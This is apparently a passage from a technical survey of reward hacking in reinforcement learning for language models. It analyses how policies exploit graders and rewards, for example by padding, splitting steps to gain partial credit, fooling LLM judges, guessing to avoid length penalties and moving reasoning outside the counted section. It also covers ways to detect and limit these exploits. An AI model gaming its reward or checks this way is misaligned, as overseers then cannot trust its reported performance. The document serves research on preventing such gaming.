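The grader would have to be quite bad for this to happen. Suppose it accepts every correct prediction, rejects every wrong prediction of one sentence, and accepts a share $f$ of the wrong predictions of three sentences. One sentence still earns 0.70 on average, and three sentences earn

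$$0.343 + 0.657f$$

Three sentences get a higher reward only if $f$ is above 0.54, which means the grader misses more than half of the errors. That seems unlikely for plain contradictions, but it might be possible for hedged text, such as a prediction that Ana pays with a note or perhaps with coins and will get some change if she has overpaid.

Vague predictions can succeed with a less lenient grader when they are also short. "The text then explains the next step" fits almost any document, so a lenient grader might accept it as having the same meaning as the real sentence. In our example, such phrases earn more reward than an honest attempt once the grader accepts them more than 70% of the time. *One token to fool LLM-as-a-Judge* raises the problem of generative graders accepting near-empty answers. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) cites that paper in its work on predicting exploits before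 training.

Rewards based on meaning can also encourage padding if they don't require the output to match a particular stretch of text. *Source-Grounded Semantic Reinforcement Learning for Low-Resource Target-Language Generation* (2026) trained a model to write Thai. One version of the reward combined a learned relevance score with a check that the output was in Thai. With that version, outputs grew to an average of 867 characters, compared with 162 for the reference texts. A prefix reward gives a policy less incentive to pad, because the added text must match the reference and can't raise the reward above 1.

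The middle task in RLPT has its own weakness because the policy can read the sentence after the gap, and that sentence may also be part of the text the grader checks the prediction against. If so, a policy that has filled the gap correctly can copy the visible sentence onto the end at almost no risk, which makes the prediction longer without raising its reward. It would be more harmful if the policy skipped the gap and only paraphrased the visible sentence. A careful grader should reject that, but the paraphrase shares much of its content with the reference, particularly if the missing sentence was short.

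Li and colleagues don't report how often their grader agreed with people, so the rate of such mistakes is unknown. An audit should cover predictions at several stages of training, since Wang and colleagues' recall measure also looked accurate before they trained a policy on it. It would help to record the grader's error rate separately for fragments, single sentences and longer predictions, because the incentive depends on how these rates differ.

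### When the answer key is somebody else's text

Even a perfect grader can only check whether the prediction matches what the author wrote. In the example with Ana, "The change is 8 euros" is correct and answers the question, but it earns nothing because the author first mentioned the 20-euro note. The prefix reward removed the penalty for continuing past a full stop, but it still rejects a correct continuation that proceeds differently from the author's.

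*From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) criticises this kind of training for a related reason. Raw text provides no objective way to verify an answer, so the methods turn text prediction into what the paper calls a pseudo-reward. Unlike an equation with one right solution, a paragraph can usually continue in several sensible ways.

These rejections favour the most common way of continuing a document, so they bias the policy instead of mostly adding noise. A policy that finds a shorter proof than the author's will receive less reward than one that predicts the usual proof. A policy also gains reward by repeating errors in the text, such as the wrong date for a battle on a web page.

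Dong and colleagues argue that RPT inherently minimises reward hacking because a rule checks the prediction against real text. The rule does leave no learned grader to exploit, but it rewards a policy equally for working out the next words and for remembering them. The competition problems in RPT's training data were public, and the starting models may well have seen some of them. The same is true of the Wikipedia articles used for RLPT. Li and colleagues removed text that overlapped with their test sets, which protects the benchmark results but doesn't prevent the policy from recalling its training documents.

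The policy could earn reward by recalling a memorized reference text, without reasoning. Byte matching makes this especially easy because it rewards reproducing the exact words. One way to check would be to compare the reward on old documents with the reward on documents published after the starting model's training data was collected. A much higher reward on the old documents would suggest that much of it comes from memory, although new documents may also be harder to predict for other reasons.

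### Other ways to score a prediction

*MMRPT* (2025) trains models on text that accompanies an image. It hides a span that depends on the image and rewards the policy for predicting either the exact span or a correct beginning of it, to avoid penalising an incomplete but correct start. This rule accepts predictions that are too short, whereas the earlier RLPT relaxed its reward to accept predictions that were too long. If a partial match earned as much as a complete one, the safest choice would be to predict only the first word.

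*Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) fixes the length of each prediction, at five tokens in its examples, so the policy can't gain by stopping early or writing more. The reward measures how similar the model's internal representations of the predicted and real continuations are. Because similarity comes in degrees, a vague continuation might still earn part of the reward.

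*LoopRPT* (2026) applies RPT to models that reason by passing their internal state through the same layers several times. These models don't need to write out their intermediate steps, so those steps have no token count to inflate.

*RLP* (2025) does without predictions and graders. The policy writes some reasoning, and the reward is the resulting increase in the log-probability of the real next token:

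$$r = \log p(\text{next token} \mid \text{text, reasoning}) - \log p(\text{next token} \mid \text{text})$$

Reasoning that doesn't help earns no reward, and reasoning that misleads the model earns a negative one. A full stop or vague phrase can't affect the result, because the reward is always based on the real token.

But the reasoning itself now determines the reward, which gives the policy another way to exploit it. Quiet-STaR, an earlier method, rewarded reasoning for helping to predict the next token. According to Dong and colleagues, policies tended to exploit this by repeating the target token in their reasoning. A policy trained with RLP can't see the target token, but it might list several likely ones, since mentioning a word can make a language model more likely to write it next.

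## What happens when a failed answer is paid for its correct beginning?

Suppose a response to the pen problem multiplies correctly and then gets the subtraction wrong. An outcome reward gives it nothing, and GRPO makes the correct multiplication less likely along with the mistake. Partial credit is meant to prevent this by rewarding the steps before the first error. Unlike the prefix reward for predicting documents, it has no reference text to match, so a grader must decide how much of the policy's reasoning is correct.

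VPPO (Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization), the method that led to step inflation in *Save the Good Prefix*, gives a failed answer partial credit for its correct beginning.

### How much of a wrong answer is right?

*Save the Good Prefix* examined 3,000 wrong responses from the early training of Qwen3-4B-Base, using a process reward model (PRM) to locate the first error in each. In 88% of them, at least one correct step came before the first error, and this correct beginning made up 34% of the steps on average. In a check on 300 responses, the PRM's placement of the error matched that of OpenAI's o1 model in 60.3% of cases, was earlier in 25.0% and was later in 9.3%. If o1's placements were right, the correct beginning's true average share is probably above 34%.

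A second experiment tested whether these beginnings are useful. The model tried each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems 32 times, then continued 32 times from the correct beginning of each failed attempt. On eight problems, every original attempt failed but some continuation succeeded. The reverse happened on one problem.

This comparison favours the continuations, because a problem with 32 failures can get up to 1,024 continuations. Extra attempts help even when they start from scratch. After VPPO training, the same model solved 42.1% of AIME problems at least once in 32 attempts and 53.4% in 128 attempts.

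A correct beginning can also fail to lead to a solution. *Re²* (2026) counted cases in which continuing from the first part of a wrong response did clearly worse than starting again. Those parts were fixed proportions of the response and may have included errors, but the paper also describes early reasoning that looks promising and never reaches a solution.

The argument for partial credit is strongest on prompts where every response fails, because GRPO then learns nothing. *Save the Good Prefix* analyzes a simplified problem with $H$ steps, two choices at each step and only one correct path. It proves that learning from right answers alone takes a number of samples that grows at least as fast as $2^H/H$, while partial credit needs a number roughly proportional to $H$. But the proof assumes that the number of steps is fixed and that only steps on the correct path earn credit. In practice,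 the policy determines how many steps it writes, and a PRM can give credit to a true statement that doesn't help reach the answer.

### From the first error to an advantage

VPPO prompts the policy to number its steps. If the final answer is wrong, the PRM scores each step, and VPPO treats the first step scoring below 0.8 as the first error. On 1,700 wrong solutions with known error positions, this method identified the first error exactly 63.2% of the time. It flagged an earlier step in 25.0% of cases, which only withholds some credit, and a later one in 7.3%, which rewards a mistake. It found no error in the remaining 4.5%, and VPPO gives no partial credit in such cases.

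A right answer earns 1 at its last token. A wrong answer earns $\alpha = 0.5$ at the end of its correct beginning. Each token is credited with whatever reward comes at or after it:

$$A_{i,t} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ \alpha & \text{if it is wrong and the token is in the rewarded beginning} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

VPPO averages these values over each response's tokens, averages the results over the group, and subtracts that group average from every token's value. It doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which avoids magnifying small differences between responses.

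On prompts the policy usually gets right, the group average exceeds 0.5, so even a correct beginning gets a negative advantage. For the instruction-tuned model, Qwen3-4B, VPPO raises those negative values to zero. Partial credit therefore reinforces correct beginnings mainly on hard prompts.

Accuracy fell when $\alpha$ got close to the reward for a right answer. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 35.3% to 35.4% with $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.7, but 33.0% with $\alpha$ at 0.9, slightly below ordinary GRPO.

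### Splitting the step that contains the error

Suppose a wrong response has 400 tokens in three steps. The first two are correct and have 100 tokens each. The third has 200 tokens, and the mistake is in the last 50. The PRM gives the third step one low score, so the 150 correct tokens at its start get no credit.

Now suppose the policy divides the third step into four steps of 50 tokens without changing the reasoning. The first three of these pass and the last fails. The table is for a group that also contains one right response and two wrong ones with no correct steps, and it leaves out the few tokens needed for the extra step numbers.

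| | Third step whole | Third step split |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the correct beginning | 200 | 350 |
| Average over the response | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Average over the group | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Advantage of each token in the beginning | +0.19 | +0.14 |
| Advantage of each later token | −0.31 | −0.36 |
| Sum over all 400 tokens | −25 | +31 |

Splitting the step moves 150 tokens from a negative advantage to a positive one, and the response as a whole goes from discouraged to encouraged. The reward is 0.5 in both columns because VPPO gives it once, however long the correct beginning is, but more tokens get credit for it after the split. If the error were in the first step, splitting could also raise the reward from 0 to 0.5.

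The 150 tokens are correct, so the split makes the credit more accurate in this example. But the policy has no advance information about where it will go wrong, and it can learn to split everything.

When VPPO rewarded the whole correct beginning of a failed answer, the average number of steps on AIME 2025 rose substantially during training. *Save the Good Prefix* includes a 26-step solution to a short algebra problem about an inverse function. Steps 6 and 13 both restate the same fact from the question, and step 26 only gives the final answer. With the corrected reward, the policy solved the same problem in four steps. Both solutions are correct, so neither would have received partial credit. The policy that wrote 26 steps had apparently learned to add steps on problems it failed and carried the habit over to problems it solved, as Rahman and colleagues' policy seems to have done under a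 different reward.

### Leaving the last stretch unrewarded

The remedy is to withhold credit from the last $c$ tokens before the first wrong step. According to *Save the Good Prefix*, small steps added near the error then fall into this unrewarded buffer and no longer add to the rewarded text.

In our example, that is only partly true. With a cut of 100 tokens, the answer keeps 100 rewarded tokens if the third step is whole and 250 if it is split. Splitting still gains 150 tokens because it moves the error boundary and the start of the buffer by the same amount.

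The cut does change the credit for the new step breaks, which come at tokens 250, 300 and 350. Without a cut, the first two are in the rewarded part, so training makes them more likely. With a cut of 100 tokens, all three get a negative advantage. This may be why the remedy works. But if a long step has 300 correct tokens before its mistake, a break near the start of that step comes before the 100 tokens that are cut, so it still gets credit.

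The policy can also delay the risky step by restating the question, listing the given facts or explaining its plan at length. If these sentences are correct and far enough from the error, they get the same advantage as useful reasoning.

Encouragingly, step counts stayed much lower with a cut as long as the prompt than without one. But *Save the Good Prefix* gives no token counts, so the policy may have written fewer steps without writing less text. We would need the length of the correct beginnings, and some measure of how much of that text helps, to tell whether the policy was now being rewarded for padding steps instead of splitting them.

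The next table compares three ways of choosing the cut for Qwen3-4B-Base. Accuracy is the average over eight mathematics benchmarks, with 16 responses per problem.

| Unrewarded stretch before the error | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 34.4% |
| 10% of the response | 34.5% |
| 200 tokens | 34.9% |
| As many tokens as the prompt | 35.4% |

The 10% cut would be 40 tokens in our example, too short to cover the first two new breaks, which might explain why it helped so little. But the differences are small, and most of the half-point gap between the last two rows comes from one competition, where the prompt-length cut scored 11.0% and the fixed cut 8.1%. The step counts cover only the prompt-length cut, so we don't know whether the other two also stopped the inflation.

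A longer question does not obviously call for a longer buffer. *Save the Good Prefix* acknowledges that this choice is unlikely to be best everywhere, that the method still depends on the policy's own step numbering, and that step inflation needs a more principled solution. These caveats seem fair, because the cut suppresses the exploit the researchers measured but the policy still controls both the step boundaries and the amount of safe text before an error.

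### Two other ways to give partial credit

*Save the Good Prefix* compares VPPO with two rewards that give the whole response a single score. The first comes from Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonFlux-PRM*. It averages the PRM's step scores and mixes the result with the reward $y$ for a right answer:

$$r = 0.8 \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} s_k + 0.2 \cdot y$$

With these weights, a wrong answer can receive a higher reward than a right one. A wrong response whose steps average 0.9 gets 0.72, while a right response whose steps average 0.6 gets 0.68. The policy can also raise the average by adding easy steps.

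The choice of PRM may matter as much as the formula. Zou and colleagues designed a PRM for long, exploratory reasoning after finding that existing PRMs were poor at judging it. They report an average gain of 4.5% from using theirs in reinforcement learning. The description of the VPPO comparison doesn't identify the PRM that scored the steps for this baseline.

The second reward depends on the share of steps before the first error. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization*, give a wrong response with $g$ correct steps before its first error, out of $n$ in total,

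$$r = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-10\left(\frac{g}{n} - 0.5\right)\right)}$$

If the error is in the fourth of five steps, the reward is 0.73. Either splitting each of the three correct steps in two or stopping immediately after the mistake raises it to 0.92. Chen and colleagues limit the damage by using this reward only in the first three of twelve passes through the data, and only when every response in the group is wrong, so it never competes directly with the reward for a right answer.

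This formula can still favour responses that reach the length limit before answering. If such a response contains no error, its share of correct steps is 1 and it should earn 0.99. Chen and colleagues consider these unfinished solutions valuable, and some are, but a policy could also earn nearly full credit by writing correct text until the limit.

In their own experiments with five models, the method's average accuracy on nine benchmarks was 0.7 to 2.5 points higher than GRPO's in runs with the best settings. They say the gains vary by benchmark and are smaller when responses go wrong early.

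The VPPO comparison used different constants, which *Save the Good Prefix* says Chen and colleagues supplied by email. With the constants as printed, even a wrong response with no detected error earns a reward of less than 0.0001. In a group with a right answer, the method is then practically ordinary GRPO. In a group where every response is wrong, dividing by the standard deviation could magnify the tiny differences in reward. Either way, the comparison doesn't test the reward that Chen and colleagues describe.

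### Accuracy against GRPO

The table gives average accuracy on the same eight benchmarks, as *Save the Good Prefix* reports it.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 16.8% | 37.1% |
| GRPO | 33.7% | 36.6% | 42.9% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 34.0% | 37.0% | 43.3% |
| Average step score plus right answer | 31.8% | 35.2% | 39.8% |
| Share of correct steps | 32.4% | 35.0% | 43.1% |
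| VPPO with the prompt-length cut | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.8% |

VPPO has the highest average for every model. It leads ordinary GRPO by 1.4 to 1.9 points, but VPPO also doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the third row is the fairer baseline. VPPO leads that baseline by 1.0 to 1.5 points, and for the 8-billion-parameter model, about three quarters of the lead comes from a single competition. When VPPO did divide by the standard deviation, it did worse than ordinary GRPO on that model, reaching 35.9% at best.

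Some evidence suggests that partial credit helps with hard problems. With 128 attempts per AIME problem, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 59.9% of the problems at least once after training with VPPO and 53.3% after training with GRPO. The other two models gained 3.5 and 2.5 points.

The version with step inflation also improved accuracy, reaching 34.4% on Qwen3-4B-Base, slightly above both versions of GRPO. Splitting steps was wasteful and probably lowered accuracy by about a point, but it didn't cause the collapse that Gao and colleagues saw with summed step scores. This may be because VPPO's partial reward is capped and right answers always receive a higher reward. All these results come from mathematics problems and responses of at most 4,096 tokens.

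### Rewarding less of the beginning

Later work is more cautious about giving positive credit. In *Cliff*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to find the first mistake, but they give no extra credit for the text before it, explicitly to avoid length hacking. Tokens after the mistake still get the usual penalty. A response that exceeds the length limit counts as wrong from its first token, the opposite of how Chen and colleagues' reward would treat it.

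*Cliff* also claims that its method is naturally resistant to reward hacking, because making a mistake later is always better than making it earlier. But a policy can delay a mistake with padding, which brings it no closer to an answer. The two precautions are a better reason to expect resistance to reward hacking than this argument is.

A correct beginning that is given zero credit may not stay at zero, because Han and colleagues subtract the group's average token advantage at the end. Suppose a group has one right response of 100 tokens and one wrong response of 300, with the mistake after the first 100. Before the subtraction, each token has an advantage of +1 in the right response, 0 in the wrong response's correct beginning, and −1 in its last 200 tokens. The average is −0.25, so subtracting it raises the correct beginning to +0.25. This happens when wrong responses are much longer than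 right ones, which is common on hard problems.

The method's advantages depend on a mixture of right and wrong answers, so it offers no clear signal when all the responses fail, which is when partial credit would help most. Han and colleagues still report an average improvement of 7% over GRPO across 12 combinations of models and tasks.

*Well Begun, Half Done* (2025) instead scores a beginning by what follows from it. The policy keeps a fixed proportion of a response, completes it several times, and receives a higher reward when more of the completions succeed. A useless sentence therefore gets no reward for being true. Generating the extra completions requires more compute. The fixed proportion also leaves a loophole, because adding text to the end of a response lengthens the retained beginning, which can then contain more of the solution.

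## How can length exploitation be detected and limited?

No single measurement is enough to detect length exploitation. For example, step counts alone couldn't show whether VPPO's corrected reward had stopped the model from padding. The training reward is the worst measurement to use alone, because a successful exploit raises it.

### Over-optimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true performance changes as a policy trains on an imperfect reward. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences between pairs of answers. When a policy trained on a proxy's scores, its gold score first rose and then fell, while its proxy score kept rising.

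They measured the policy's distance from its starting point with the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two policies give to the same responses and is 0 if the policies are identical. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The starting policy's score is 0. The constant $\alpha$ describes how quickly the gold score rises with distance, and $\beta$ how quickly that improvement wears off. Both come from fitting the curve to the results. The gold score peaks at

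$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta\, d^*$$

With $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.3$, for example, the score reaches its peak of 2.2 at a distance of 7.4 and returns to 0 at 20.1. For any values of the constants, the score returns to 0 at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

Larger proxies and more preference data led to higher gold scores. A penalty on the KL divergence made the gold score level off earlier but did not improve it at any given KL distance, so it acted much like early stopping. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that this result may depend on their training settings. In a controlled experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a stronger KL penalty lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1% because it held the policy to the starting model's mix of rewarded outputs.

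Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, it grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

Moving the policy further than about $\log M$ therefore gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. More data raises this limit only slowly, by less than 3% when going from 300,000 to 600,000 comparisons. Aouad and colleagues tested the law by selecting or reweighting the starting model's responses, so it may not describe how a reinforcement learning run progresses.

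Controlling length does not stop over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to methods such as DPO. A length correction changed the win rate at a given KL divergence, but over-optimisation continued and may have worsened.

### Later runs

True performance doesn't always rise and then fall as a proxy reward is optimised. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a counterexample in which the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant. This proxy ranks all outputs correctly, so picking the output it scores highest does no harm. How true performance changes depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the outputs that optimisation selects.

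Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions using rubric rewards, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate test. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. Dropping a random 30% to 50% of the rubric criteria at each step slowed the decline but did not stop it.

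*Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model with GRPO, and the model's accuracy fell from the first checkpoint reported. Between training steps 15 and 45, the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 held-out examples dropped from 50% to 33%. The KL divergence was still below 0.01, so a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee a run is safe. By the end, answers were 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon, and accuracy on a larger test had fallen by 43 points.

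*Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports an even wider gap with PRMs. In one run, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy stayed near zero. To find out what the PRM was rewarding, the researchers rephrased the trained policy's responses without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.64 to 0.47, so part of the reward had come from wording. This test can be used on tasks without an answer key.

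### What to track, and what each signal misses

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward against a held-out check | Rising reward without better performance | Exploits that also fool the check |
| Number of segments | Splitting and merging | Padding inside segments |
| Tokens per segment | One-word steps, or whole solutions in one step | Filler in segments of normal size |
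| Repetition | Copied passages | The same point in new words |
| Share of responses cut off at the limit | Runaway length | Padding that ends before the limit |
| Accuracy at matched length | Whether a gain depends on writing more | Useless text that both policies write |

Checking accuracy on held-out problems matters even when a rule computes the reward. *DAPO* reports that the final training reward often had little correlation with accuracy on new problems, and attributes this to overfitting. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) describes a run whose reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The check also needs enough samples. Verma describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when it was expanded from 36 samples to 500.

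If another model checks the outputs, the policy may learn to fool it too. Yang and colleagues argue that a judge with a fixed bias can't make the two scores diverge, since the bias would shift all of that judge's scores by the same amount. But they acknowledge that a judge's errors can change as the policy changes. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained with judges that reason before scoring kept improving according to a separate, stronger judge. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes findings of this kind and attributes part of the success to adversarial outputs that exploit the judge's weaknesses. Two judges that agree may therefore share the same weaknesses.

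The number of segments and the number of tokens per segment are most useful together. More segments with fewer tokens in each suggests that the policy is splitting segments, while fewer, longer segments suggest merging. If both counts rise, the policy is writing more text, but neither count measures whether that text is useful.

A program that looks for exact copies can detect repetition with little compute, but one missed the repetition in Cheng and colleagues' run because the policy rephrased it. Checks every 20 steps may also come too late, since that run collapsed within five updates. Developers can measure segment counts, copied text and the share of responses cut off at every update, because none of these needs a second model, and run the judge model, which takes more compute, only at regular intervals.

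Researchers should record all lengths separately for right and wrong answers. In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with a reward for short responses. Average length fell at first and then rose again, mainly because wrong answers got longer. From the overall average alone, researchers could have seen only that the reward had stopped shortening responses.

### Accuracy at matched length

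Suppose a policy solves 90% of easy problems in 400 tokens and 30% of hard ones in 1,600. After training, it pads the easy solutions to 1,600 tokens but solves no more problems than before. If the test has equal numbers of easy and hard problems, accuracy among the 1,600-token responses rises from 30% to 60%, because that group now includes the easy problems. A comparison of accuracy before and after training therefore has to match responses by problem as well as by length.

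He and colleagues did this within a single model by sampling many responses to each question and comparing each response's length with that of the correct responses to the same question. On questions that the model solved more than 25% and up to 75% of the time, accuracy was highest around the average length of a correct response and lower for shorter and longer responses. Length made little difference on easier or harder questions.

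*Re²* sampled 128 responses per problem and found that longer ones were less often correct, but suggests that a poor start causes both the extra length and the failure, in which case cutting responses short wouldn't fix the start. To check whether training has made a policy more accurate or only made its responses longer, a developer can compare the old and new policies' accuracy at each of several token limits. This comparison can still mislead if one policy has learned to plan for a limit and the other hasn't.

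### DAPO's penalty for overlong responses

*DAPO* first excluded from the update any responses that reached the length limit, instead of scoring them as wrong. This raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30% to 36%. But excluding these responses can't discourage the policy from running past the limit.

They then added a penalty that begins before the limit:

$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |y| \le L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} \\[1ex] \dfrac{(L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}}) - |y|}{L_{\text{cache}}} & \text{if } L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} < |y| \le L_{\max} \\[2ex] -1 & \text{if } |y| > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

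The maximum length $L_{\max}$ was 20,480 tokens and the penalty zone $L_{\text{cache}}$ was 4,096, so the first 16,384 tokens were free. For a response of 18,432 tokens, the penalty is

$$\frac{16{,}384 - 18{,}432}{4{,}096} = -0.5$$

*DAPO* adds this to a reward of 1 for a right answer or −1 for a wrong one.

| Response length | Penalty | Total if right | Total if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 0 | 1 | −1 |
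| 18,432 tokens | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 20,480 tokens | −1 | 0 | −2 |

Under the length penalty, a correct answer at the length limit still receives a higher reward than a short wrong one. Accuracy rose from 38% to 41% when the researchers added the penalty, but they introduced their changes one after another, so the gain might have been different in another order. The penalty also does not discourage a policy from padding a 500-token solution to 16,000 tokens.

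### Relative penalties and budgets

To shorten ordinary responses, a reward has to favor shorter ones even when they are well below the length limit. Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 (2025) used a length penalty for this purpose, and *Learning When to Stop* (2025) adapted it for a model that reasons in internal states instead of written tokens. The adapted penalty applies only to correct answers and compares each one's length with the others in its group. It averages zero across the correct answers, so the group's total reward rises only if accuracy does.

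This was meant to stop the model from trading accuracy for brevity, but the penalty alone could still cause that trade, probably because training acts on the differences between responses. If two correct answers get +0.1 and −0.1 for length, the update favours the shorter one, even though these values sum to zero. After both become shorter, the next update again favours the shorter one.

L1 (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) puts a length budget in the prompt instead. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which largely follows its method, gives the reward as

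$$r = r_{\text{task}} - \alpha\,\big|\,l_{\text{target}} - l_y\big|$$

where $l_y$ is the response's length and $l_{\text{target}}$ is the length that the prompt requests. L1 draws its targets from a continuous range during training. The INTELLECT-2 team used a few fixed values, such as 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens, to make the task easier to learn.

The absolute value penalises short responses as well as long ones. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.0005 and the target is 4,000 tokens. A policy that solves the problem in 1,000 tokens and stops there loses 1.5, which exceeds the reward for a right answer if the task reward is 1. It can avoid this loss by adding 3,000 tokens of filler. The variant L1-Max instead requests a maximum length in its prompt, which *Just Enough Thinking* (2025) reproduces. A reward that penalises only excess length would remove this reason to pad.

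### Collapse under a length penalty

In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether the reward for wrong answers can safely depend on length. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 1,200 steps. Every run gave right answers a bonus for brevity, and some also added a length term, weighted by $\beta$, to the reward for wrong answers. Before training, the model solved 88.8% of MATH-500 problems and averaged 5,553 tokens.

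| Length term for wrong answers | Accuracy after training | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| None, second run | 59.6% | 591 |
| $\beta = 0.01$ | 65.8% | 901 |
| $\beta = 0.05$ | 61.8% | 991 |
| $\beta = 0.10$ | 66.2% | 1,453 |

Lee and colleagues blame GRPO's normalisation, which magnifies small differences in length when every response to a prompt is wrong. Two wrong answers of 1,000 and 1,001 tokens then get advantages of +1 and −1, however small $\beta$ is. Over many updates, this could push the policy towards writing almost nothing.

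However, the printed reward for these runs doesn't match the explanation. A wrong answer of $\ell$ tokens receives $-\beta(1 - \ell/L)$, where $L$ is the maximum length, so *longer* wrong answers get a higher reward. The analysis assumes a penalty of $-\beta\ell$ instead. Either the printed formula has a sign error or something else caused the collapse. The five runs are also weak evidence on their own. Four of them collapsed, and if $\beta$ made no difference, there would still be a 40% chance that the one that didn't collapse was one of the two runs without $\beta$. Lee and colleagues do report the same pattern across a wider set of 11 reward designs.

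ACOER gives a brevity bonus only to correct answers and measures it against a budget based on the recent average length of correct answers. It reduces the bonus when accuracy drops. On MATH-500, ACOER cut tokens by 62% while keeping accuracy close to the original model's. Reducing the bonus when accuracy drops is probably the most important safeguard, since limiting the bonus to correct answers didn't prevent the collapse in the second run.

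*DAPO*'s final recipe avoids the problem because it discards such prompts, so length can never be the only difference within a group.

### Which problems should get more room?

*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) notes that shortening responses tends to reduce accuracy more on some problems than on others. A uniform length penalty can stop the policy from finishing the solution to a hard problem, or from ever learning a long method, as in Tsilivis and colleagues' multiplication task.

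*Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) relaxes the length penalty on hard problems. For correct answers, it multiplies the penalty by $s^\gamma$, where $s$ is the share of attempts that succeed. If $\gamma$ is 1 and the policy solves a problem once in eight attempts, the penalty is an eighth of its full value. Responses cut off at the limit always get the full penalty, so the policy can't benefit by using up its whole budget without answering.

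He and colleagues question the assumption that harder problems need more tokens. When they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to write less, its accuracy improved on many problems that it had previously solved 25% to 50% of the time. Their method, CARE, sorts a group of responses by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter and longer halves. The reward is

$$r = y + d\,\frac{L}{L_{\max}}$$

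where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $L$ is the response's length. The direction $d$ is +1 if the longer half was more accurate, −1 if the shorter half was, and 0 if they tied. When all the answers are right or all are wrong, the halves tie and length has no effect.

With small groups, though, the direction is often due to chance. If length has no effect on a problem that the policy solves half the time, the two halves of an eight-response group still differ in accuracy 73% of the time. These errors go in both directions and should mostly cancel over many updates, but they add noise. He and colleagues report gains of up to 4 points over GRPO on a 2026 competition test and, for Qwen3-4B, 37% fewer tokens than the original model.

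In one experiment, models trained with a fixed reward for length produced longer responses, as intended. However, the later growth in length tended to come with more cyclic repetition, so the extra tokens may not have been useful reasoning.

### Guessing without reasoning

A length penalty can make guessing earn more reward than reasoning. If a correct answer earns 1, a random guess on a question with four options earns 0.25 on average. If reasoning raises the chance of success to 40% but incurs a length penalty of 0.2, it earns only 0.20 on average, so the policy does better to guess. The risk is greatest on hard questions, where reasoning is long and often fails.

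Responses can also shrink without a length penalty. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that GRPO with a weak KL penalty produced short answers, some without any reasoning, that still earned a positive reward. The paper attributes this to GRPO's division by response length.

*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) reports a similar collapse in models trained to be less sycophantic, and found that a minimum length made training steadier. A minimum prevents one-word answers, but a policy can reach it with filler, as the chart models did.

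*Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that response length fell to nearly zero under ordinary GRPO. The paper's own method rewards substantive reasoning steps and includes a length penalty. Without the penalty, responses grew until training became unstable, but with it, length stayed within a narrow range.

### Reasoning outside the counted part

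Some length limits cover only part of the response, so the policy can move its reasoning elsewhere. This is clearest in hybrid models, which can answer with or without a separate reasoning section. Some training methods count a response as "non-thinking" if it begins with the marker that closes the reasoning section, and they give a higher reward for a correct non-thinking answer. The policy can write the marker first and then reason at length in its answer.

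*Thinking Leakage* (2026) describes an earlier method that did not cap non-thinking responses, which were nearly as long as its thinking ones. The extra reasoning affects accuracy figures as well as costs. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) found that a large part of the improvement from training in non-thinking mode came from reasoning that the model already used in thinking mode. A developer who saw only the mode label and the accuracy might conclude that the model had learned to solve problems without reasoning.

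Counting the whole response closes this loophole, but it also limits useful reasoning in the thinking mode. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) instead caps the length of non-thinking responses separately for each question, based on the length of the solutions the model writes after thinking. It gives any non-thinking response above the cap a reward of −2. A policy could still fit some reasoning under the cap, particularly on questions with long solutions.

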